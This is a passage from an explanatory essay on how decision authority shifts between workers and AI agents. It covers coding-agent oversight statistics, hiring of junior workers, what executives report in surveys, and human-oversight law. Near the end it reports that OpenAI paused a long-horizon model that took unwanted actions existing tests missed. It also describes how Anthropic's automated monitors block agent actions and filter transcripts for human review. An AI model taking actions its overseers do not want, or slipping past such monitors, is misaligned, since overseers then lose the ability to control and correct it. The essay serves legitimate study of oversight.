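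Systems in the manager role assigned shifts or made recommendations that everyone expected staff to follow. A recruiting director said that once his system made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He had formal authority to choose differently, and the system would look like an adviser on an organisation chart.

A firm can turn an AI agent's advice into instructions without changing the software, just by making staff justify themselves every time they depart from it. This happened to the bank manager who had to explain every refusal but no approvals.

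The underlying problem is that workers answer for outcomes the system largely decides, which Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry. The remedy depends on the role. A doctor needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and a loan officer needs a way to record an event such as a flood and reopen the case. Staff who take orders from a scheduling system need to see its pattern over many weeks. One restaurant worker wondered why the same colleague always got the same station, and explaining a single shift wouldn't have answered his question.

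Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these roles exist, but not how common they are. Most of the systems were specialised tools for diagnosis, lending and scheduling, rather than agents that plan and carry out work. An agent could play all three roles in one morning by advising a company's buyer on quality, rejecting a supplier and telling the warehouse when to expect a delivery.

### How programmers' supervision changes with experience

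Software developers can often choose between designs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now step in when needed instead of approving each step.

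That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Some new users may have taken a while to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

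People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed what they wanted in only 5%. Most of these interruptions probably concerned execution decisions, as Anthropic defined them in its study of 400,000 coding sessions.

The agent seems to have put more of the planning decisions to people when it stopped on its own. In 35% of those stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give people real choices, but the agent selects which ones to raise. If it treats the length of a flour contract as settled, it won't ask the baker about it. Anthropic's own model also sorted the reasons for stopping, so the percentages are approximate.

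### Fewer questions about larger choices

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The company replaced routine approvals with automated checks as the default because it thinks people who face many such requests start approving them by habit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it benefits when customers let its agent run for longer.

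The two rates don't come from a controlled comparison, so they don't show that people think about plans but approve actions without thinking. Most single actions are routine, such as opening a file, and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many choices, so the same person is more likely to find something to change. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way to ask for a revision. And the people who use plans may differ from those who approve each action, or may be doing harder work.

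An approval rate doesn't show how carefully someone is checking. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 requests are for actions the user wouldn't want. A careful user rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A careless user who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the unwanted actions.

The 3% rejection rate also complicates the finding that experienced users interrupt more. Suppose a new user sees four requests in each turn and rejects 3% of them. If the rejections are independent, he rejects at least one request in about 11% of turns. If Anthropic's 5% interruption rate for new users doesn't include these rejections, he may be intervening more often than the experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns. Someone who switches to automatic approval might interrupt more but still correct the agent less overall.

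For a fair test, researchers could randomly assign 200 buyers to approve either an agent's purchasing plan or each of its actions, with the same three-year commitment in both. They would then count how many buyers in each group noticed the commitment and deliberately accepted or rejected it. Both groups should have equal time, since buyers who review plans might otherwise do better only because they spend longer on them.

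Even without such a test, there is a good argument for having the agent ask fewer questions, each about a larger choice. If the baker spends 20 seconds on each of 60 requests, that takes 20 minutes. She could instead spend ten minutes on each of two questions, one about what she wants from a supplier and one about the final terms. Twenty seconds is barely enough to read an email, but in ten minutes she could ask what happens if her biggest customer leaves.

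A question about a plan also comes early, when the plan is still easy to change. If she says at the start that she won't sign for more than a year, the agent can ask every mill for a one-year price. If she objects only when the contract is ready, she may have to reopen talks with mills she has already turned down.

Asking less often helps only if the agent asks about the right things. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential. If a contract involves five important choices and the agent recognises each with 80% probability, it will miss one on average. An agent that asks before each action at least shows the user every step, and an attentive user might catch an important choice the agent didn't recognise.

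The baker can use different designs for different parts of the contract. She could approve the plan, let the agent send routine emails freely, have it check with her if a mill offers something outside the plan, and sign the contract herself. An extra approval step for actions that are hard to undo would take little of her time if they are as rare as they seem to be elsewhere. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through other companies' software appeared irreversible.

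She would still depend on the agent to tell her when an offer falls outside the plan and to show her the suppliers worth considering. She could ask it to list the mills it left out, with a reason for each, and phone one of them.

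## Which workers direct agents well and which lose ground

The baker can question her agent's list of mills because she has bought flour for years. Someone who had never run a bakery might not think to ask the same agent how the flour bakes. If only a master baker could ask useful questions, a small group of experts would end up directing agents, but far more people could do it if a few years in the trade were enough.

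### Skill and success in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on this is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covers roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

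These shares treat every decision as equally important. A loan officer could make seven of ten planning decisions about a report, including its title and charts, while the agent decided which late payments count as defaults. It's also unclear whose decision it is when a person accepts an agent's suggestion. The analysts who evaluated the farm advice service usually adopted the method their agent favoured, and a reader of the transcript could attribute that choice to the analysts or to the agent.

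The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task, whatever their job. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written code counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the person's aim as achieved and found hard evidence of this, such as passing tests.

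| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate level and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The first two rows compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, so novices don't do worse simply because they attempt different things. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, where verified success rises by at least 13 percentage points, compared with at most five between intermediate and expert.

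This pattern roughly matches Autor's argument that AI would help people with some foundation in a field. Success should keep climbing steeply towards the top of the scale if only elite specialists could direct agents, and novices should do about as well as everyone else if no skill were necessary.

Training in software mattered less. Software workers reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Managers may be good at delegating, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to say in the chat when they get what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. These comparisons may also understate the effect of software training, because a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent is probably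 more technical than most lawyers.

Experts also left more of the work to the agent. A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts may give up more execution decisions because their instructions are good enough that they don't need to make those decisions themselves.

Anthropic's own model rated both people's expertise and the success of their sessions. Apart from the company's interest in selling the product, this is a problem because a person may look less expert when a session goes badly. One sign of expertise was whether the person tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the person. Some of the link between expertise and success could therefore come from the ratings. A skills test before the session would avoid this.

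Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards. A script that ran without errors would count as a success even if it applied a terrible lending rule. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions there.

### Why agents may reward different skills

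Earlier AI assistants seemed to help beginners most. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with a total of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers with a tool that suggested code completions finished about 26% more tasks, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

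These trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the tool only filled in code after a developer had decided what to write. More recently, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor, a programming tool that already offered code completion, released an agent in November 2024. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post for Cursor's own website, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept the completion tool's suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept the agent's code.

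In usage data from 86,665 developers, an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a modestly higher acceptance rate for the agent's edits, by 6%, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* If the average developer accepted half of the edits, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%.

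The advantage might reverse because an agent needs more direction than code completion does. Both supply the knowledge of commands and syntax that a beginner lacks, but someone has to tell an agent what the code should do and judge whether it does it. Experienced developers were also somewhat more likely to send the agent planning messages before it wrote any code. At the bank, software that finishes sentences could help a new assistant write a refusal letter almost as well as a senior officer. But to direct an agent's analysis of the bakery, the assistant would have to know that a single year's profit can mislead.

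How often people accept an agent's code is a poor measure of their skill, though. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may accept more because they are better at using agents, more confident that they can evaluate the code, or working on better-defined tasks. They may also trust the agent too much. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which is hard to explain if acceptance reflects programming skill. The designers may have asked for simpler things or been less able to spot errors.

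Sarkar also found that organisations merged 39% more code changes into their software after the agent became the default, with no significant change in how often they reversed them. This comparison used only 24 organisations with access to Cursor and eight without. More code doesn't mean proportionately more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which tracked more than 100,000 developers, found that successive AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

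How people check an agent's work gives a better idea of who can supervise it. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found that a project's peripheral developers were more likely than its core developers to merge an agent's changes without running the automated tests. Core developers may know better what can go wrong, or they may be more careful because they have to fix it when it does. If the second explanation is right, a bank could get more careful checking from junior staff by making them responsible for what happens to the loans they approve, as long as they have enough time and authority.

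Sarkar's results don't contradict the small gap between intermediates and experts in Anthropic's data. Sarkar reports the advantage as a single figure per 6.6 years of experience, so it could grow throughout a career or appear mostly in the first few years.

### Fewer openings for young workers

People usually gain a working knowledge of a field in their first jobs, and those jobs have become harder to get in some occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest.

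An exposed occupation that started with 100 young workers therefore has 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have if it had kept pace. The researchers report that this gap was 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among more experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Declines in their employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mainly use it to assist them, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

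Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations. These occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Young workers' employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference falls to about nine points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is especially good at what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

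Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They used the CVs of about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the latest version of the paper, from May 2026, junior employment at the 10,433 adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023, again mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment continued on its earlier path.

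Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at the tasks in job advertisements, which bear more directly on who gets to decide. At the adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior jobs. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into those jobs, which would be expected if AI were letting juniors take over senior work. Juniors did get promoted slightly more often, but there is little sign yet in the advertisements of the broad gain in responsibility that Autor hoped for. A branch assistant whose manager lets her decide small loans wouldn't show up in these data unless the bank rewrote the job description.

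The fall in hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If employers expected too much, some of the jobs could return. The firms that adopted AI were much larger on average than other firms, and the data do not capture firms whose employees use AI without an official programme.

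### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also jobs people can do from home. A new loan officer who can ask a dozen small questions a day when she sits next to a senior one may ask only two when she works from home. Employers may therefore have become less willing to hire people who still need training.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this in *The Broken Ladder*, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated the effects of remote work and AI together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

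To separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, researchers need jobs affected by only one of them. Remote work is the likelier cause if hiring fell in remote jobs that AI can hardly do, and AI is the likelier cause if it fell in jobs that people do on site with a lot of help from AI. When nearly every job exposed to AI is also remote, the data contain few such cases, and the answer can depend on how researchers measure each cause.

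The timing favours remote work as the initial cause of the relative decline in junior hiring. The decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to the newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. But the article also argues that remote work and AI are connected causes, because remote work had broken junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could handle. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that a paper by the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

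By contrast, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the 18-point difference among young workers fell only to about 15. Their data cover employment rather than new hires, come from one payroll company in one country, and run to mid-2026. AI could have started to matter more after Lambert and Schindler's data end, which would help explain why the gap has kept widening. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms doesn't settle whether AI or remote work is responsible either. It accounts for changes that affect juniors across a whole industry, but firms that adopt AI early may also let more of their staff work from home.

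Fewer people learn the work when staff are remote or when agents take over routine files, but the two causes call for different remedies. If remote work is the cause, a bank could have new staff and their mentors come in on the same days. That would help much less if new staff no longer had routine files to learn from.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Young workers who do get hired may still need senior colleagues to approve what they make with AI. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, from internal documents, that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. A senior vice president reportedly described this as one of several safeguards after a series of outages (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*, Fortune).

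Amazon disputes this. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval, that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI, and that none involved code written by AI. The report is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon does. But many firms might find the rule it describes attractive after an expensive mistake, and such a rule would concentrate authority in senior staff even if juniors directed agents well.

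How much authority would shift to juniors and their agents depends on how much time seniors have to review their work. If agents multiplied the juniors' output, a senior engineer could have as little time for each change as the bank manager who had four minutes a file. The juniors and their agents would then decide most of what went into the changes she signed.

A rule based on seniority also treats all changes alike. A firm could instead require a second signature only for changes that could bring down a service, whoever made them, and let juniors approve the rest. The juniors would then get some practice making decisions.

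### Experienced doctors and skill loss

Senior people can also lose ground if they stop using the skills that made them good supervisors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

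Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the difference is real, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with no adenoma found. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

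But the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, so some other change could explain the result. The patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find. The centres were also much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths even if their skills were intact. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last.

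A better study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres, keep the number of examinations steady, and have every doctor do some examinations without AI throughout. The results would still apply more directly to checking work than to planning it. A doctor who stops looking for growths because software does it loses practice in the skill she needs to notice the software's mistakes, whereas someone who directs an agent may keep practising how to set goals while losing practice in the details.

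There is some evidence of a similar problem with coding agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that they made developers more productive but less able to reason about and work with their own code. The effect seems to depend on how people use AI. According to ITPro, an Anthropic study of programmers found that some participants asked for explanations along with the code, or had the AI write it and then figured out how it worked. They took longer but understood more. A worker with a daily quota of files may not have that time unless her employer allows it.

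Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to counter skill loss, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Having bank staff decide some files without agents would serve the same purpose.

### Data that could decide between the accounts

Each existing study covers one part of the process. Anthropic knows what people asked its agent to do but not whether they had permission to use the result. Payroll records show who has a job but not what that person decides. The table lists what better data should show if each prediction is right.

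| What to measure | A small group of experts keeps the decisions | Many workers gain decisions | No people keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with agents, by independently tested skill | Rises steeply up to expert level | Rises mostly up to basic competence | The same with or without a person |
| Tasks in junior jobs | Lose responsibility | Gain tasks that seniors used to do | Disappear |
| Who can approve or reject an agent's work | Fewer, more senior people | More people, including juniors | Nobody needs to |

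The first row can be read in two ways. Anthropic says that if expertise comes to matter less, models may be starting to supply the judgment that people now bring. That could mean either that anyone can direct an agent or that agents no longer need a person to direct them. Only a comparison with agents working alone would show which is true.

Researchers also need to know which workers use AI and for what. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on workplace AI use so that economists can separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Even with perfect records, the effects of agents would be hard to isolate, because firms that adopt them differ in other ways from firms that don't.

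A bank with 200 branches could separate the effects of agents from those of working from home by giving agents to 100 branches at random, and separately choosing at random which branches let new staff work from home. It would record how many assistants each branch hired, which loans they could decide without a superior, and how often they departed from the agent's recommendation. Once a year it would test the assistants on old loan files without the agent. Differences in hiring might appear within a year, but it would take several more years to learn whether assistants who started with agents became able to overrule them.

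## What organisations hand to agents and what the law reserves for people

Estimates of how much authority agents have gained rely mostly on what managers report. A bank can tell from its own records which loans its staff decide and which its agents decide, but nobody keeps such records for the whole economy.

### What managers report

In July and August 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders, most of them company executives, at large organisations that already use AI agents. According to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of these organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign contracts.

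Executives could interpret "material" very differently. One may count an agent that refunds customers $40 at a time, while another may count only an agent that picks the firm's main supplier. The 41% also includes both making decisions and approving them. An agent that approves an invoice after matching it to an order has much less influence than one that decides what to order.

About 34% of the organisations trust agents to act on financial transactions without a person's prior approval, if one combines EY's figures for firms with strong and weak controls. Yet only 21% let agents start transactions. Executives may trust agents to handle payments but not have given them that job yet, or they may have understood the two questions differently.

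The 41% also leaves out every organisation without agents. The Legal 500's *Agentic AI In The Workplace* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 17% of organisations were deploying agents in 2026. EY surveyed only large organisations, so the two samples aren't really comparable. If they were, agents would make or approve material decisions at about 7% of all organisations. The true share across all organisations is probably well below 41%.

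The research firm Vanson Bourne got higher numbers when it surveyed 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million in August and September 2026. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that between 54% and 59% of the managers, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval.

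Those two answers describe different amounts of authority. The combined figure for generative AI was 54%, but The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that only 19% let it finish a process without routine approval. The other 35% or so apparently supervise it by exception, and people there may still write the rules. A further 29% require explicit approval before generative AI acts. Help Net Security also reports that 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, so managers may not be able to report reliably who makes one.

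Organisations appear far more cautious in other surveys. Genpact's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026) found that nearly 80% of organisations keep human final approval over most of their agents' actions. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that 77% of respondents to a survey by the software company Riverbed said their organisation didn't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval.

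These results can all be true at once. If a firm's staff approve 900 of its agents' 1,000 daily actions, the firm keeps approval over most of them, but the other 100 may still include material decisions. All of these surveys, however, come from companies with something to sell. EY advises firms on AI and reports that firms with better controls save more. Avanade, which published the Vanson Bourne survey, calls itself the leading Microsoft solutions provider. Genpact sells agents, and Riverbed sells software for monitoring IT systems.

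A firm's contract records would give a better answer than its executives' impressions, as long as the firm counts the money committed as well as the number of contracts signed. If agents sign 900 contracts worth $500 each and people sign 100 worth $100,000 each, agents sign 90% of the contracts but commit only about 4% of the money.

### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build agents have published more detailed figures on their own research, which is highly skilled work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

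"Led" here means level AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Anthropic used, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises while the AI does most of the task from start to finish. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3.

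At AL4 the person still chooses what to work on, but Claude makes most of the execution decisions and probably many of the choices of approach, which are also planning decisions. How much the person decides depends on how she supervises. She might question the method halfway through or read only the final summary.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the models worked from internal records that included workplace chats on Slack. Such records may show the result an agent posted but not the conversation in which two researchers chose the method. A scale with steps can also exaggerate a change. If a quarter of the work had been just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude would have been enough to produce most of the rise. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, which would help.

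According to the company's oversight figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and further automated review passes about 50 of them to people.

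So people in this monitoring system see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and AI picks which one. Researchers also supervise the agents they start themselves, so human oversight at Anthropic isn't limited to these 50 cases. But anyone else looks at an agent's work only if an automated system has flagged a problem with it.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that very little of the text its coding agents produce is high-level planning.

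That share is a poor measure of who plans. An agent can write 5,000 lines of code and then recommend in one sentence that the team drop the project. That sentence would barely change the count, although it could matter more than all the code.

OpenAI's figures on interventions are more useful. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the agents still needed direction on longer work. But an intervention could be anything from setting a new research question to supplying a missing password, so the figure doesn't show how many consequential decisions people made.

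Researchers also have limited time to direct so much work. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. A researcher with the average load who spends half her day supervising has four hours to cover about 25 hours of agent work, or roughly ten minutes for each hour.

### An agent that OpenAI withdrew

A company can take authority back from an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole run of work and can pause it. The company then restored limited access.

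This is evidence that delegation can be reversed, but it was a fairly easy case. Few people had access, OpenAI was already watching the model closely, and researchers could go back to other tools. A bank that had stopped employing loan officers would find it much harder to withdraw a lending agent.

Withdrawing one agent may also move work to another. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, computing resources for a type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that a rise in the same work on other models offset about 85% of that fall.

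Many organisations may be unable to do even this much. In EY's survey, 65% said they could halt an agent immediately or revoke its access. Among those that had seen an agent take an incorrect action and lacked strong controls, 38% failed to stop at least one such action before it took effect. Both figures are self-reported, and EY didn't measure how serious the errors were.

### What the law requires of the person

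The laws that require human involvement don't cover most material business decisions. They mainly protect individuals from decisions about them, such as a refused loan or a dismissal, and they don't stop a baker's AI agent from signing a three-year flour contract. Company law reserves some roles for people. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every company director to be a natural person, but a director can vote for whatever an agent recommends.

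Two of the main rules on individual decisions are European: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the SCHUFA judgment interprets, and Article 14 of the AI Act. In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual | To take a real part in the decision, or to be available afterwards to hear the individual and reconsider |
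| SCHUFA judgment | A lender draws strongly on a score from another company | The same, even if the lender's staff formally make the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The AI system is high-risk | To be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| California's 2026 law | An employer dismisses a worker | To take part, so that AI doesn't dismiss the worker alone |

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank can let an agent refuse the baker's loan without human involvement only if automation is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene. She has these rights if she borrows in her own name, but may not if her bakery is a company, because the GDPR doesn't protect companies.

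The bank could instead have an employee take part in each decision, so that it isn't fully automated. A signature alone isn't enough, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities rule out token gestures and call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had shut several drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the exclusions as automated decisions.

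In the SCHUFA case, the judges counted the credit score itself as an automated decision, partly to prevent a gap in legal protection. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain a score on the grounds that the bank had made the decision, and the bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated it.

This ruling is the clearest example of a court looking at real authority instead of formal authority. It gives a bank and its credit agency a reason to show that staff weigh other evidence. But the court didn't say how often staff must depart from a score for the decision to count as theirs. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies an AI agent for lending, though a court would have to decide that in a further judgment.

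Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

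The act does not require a person to decide each case. An agent could handle 1,000 loan applications a day while a trained officer watches for problems, and the bank might still comply. The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and assessing an individual's credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, the baker has to rely on Article 22.

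A ban on firing by AI alone requires a person to take part in a dismissal, but how much it protects workers depends on what that person has to do. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slow work. A manager who only confirms that his numbers are low has taken part, but she won't learn that his scanner was broken for two weeks. SB 7, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers who relied primarily on a system's output to have a reviewer gather and consider other relevant information.

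### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. The policies then create a false sense of security, which legitimises flawed systems and lets agencies and developers avoid responsibility for them.

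Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and a legislature would never let it run alone. The legislature approves it once the agency adds human reviewers. If the reviewers catch 15% of the errors, 850 people are still wrongly refused. If the agency's caseworkers would have wrongly refused 600 without the algorithm, the oversight rule has helped to bring in a worse system.

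Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In the example, a trial of the reviewers would have revealed the 850 errors before anyone lost benefits.

One reply is that people do more in these systems than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down, and taking over when a system fails. A benefits officer who rarely finds an error may still be worth having because she listens to applicants. But Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to state which role the person is meant to fill, and someone who is there to listen shouldn't count as a safeguard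 against mistakes.

Another reply is that people can enforce even a vague requirement in court. The Uber drivers won because Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, which let the court examine what Uber's employees had done. Without the rule, Uber wouldn't have had to defend its employees' role. This is a good reason to keep such rules, though it helps only people who can afford to sue or have someone to sue for them.

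Green's proposal could also become a formality if an agency tested its reviewers on easy cases, published a long report and carried on as before. His demand for democratic approval suits a public agency better than a private bank, though a regulator could require the bank to submit the same evidence.

His criticism is strongest against rules that only require a person to take part. It is weaker against rules that specify what that person must be able to see and do, as long as somebody checks that the rules are followed. Colorado's definition of meaningful review comes close to this second kind of rule, but in Colorado the baker gets a review only after a refusal.

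### Testing whether the law protects real authority

Laws can secure a reviewer's formal authority fairly well. A court can establish whether there was a reviewer with the power to overrule the system. It is harder to prove that she had enough time, knew the alternatives and could refuse without harming her career. The European rules don't set a minimum time per case, but they put some of the cost of human involvement on every lender in the market, so lenders face less competitive pressure to do without it.

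Appeals can be misleading evidence of a reviewer's authority. Suppose the bank's agent refuses 1,000 people a year, 50 of them ask for a human review, and the reviewer reverses 20 refusals. A 40% reversal rate suggests that she has real authority, at least over those 50 cases. We can infer little from it about the other 950 people, who may have had weaker cases or may not have known they could ask.

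A regulator could have the bank pick 200 of those 950 files at random and remove the agent's decision from half of them. If reviewers approved eight of the 100 files without the agent's decision and only one of the 100 with it, the agent's refusals would be strongly influencing them. Some of the eight approvals might be the reviewers' own mistakes, so the regulator should also add files with known errors, such as a loss that the agent wrongly attributed to poor sales instead of a flood.

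Because Article 14 has been delayed, regulators could run this test at a sample of European lenders before December 2027 and repeat it a year after the duties begin. They would also need to test similar lenders outside the EU, since agents will change in the meantime. If European reviewers corrected more of the known errors and reviewers elsewhere did not, the law would probably have given reviewers more real authority. If the only change was that more files carried a reviewer's name, the law would have given reviewers only formal authority and let lenders blame them for mistakes.
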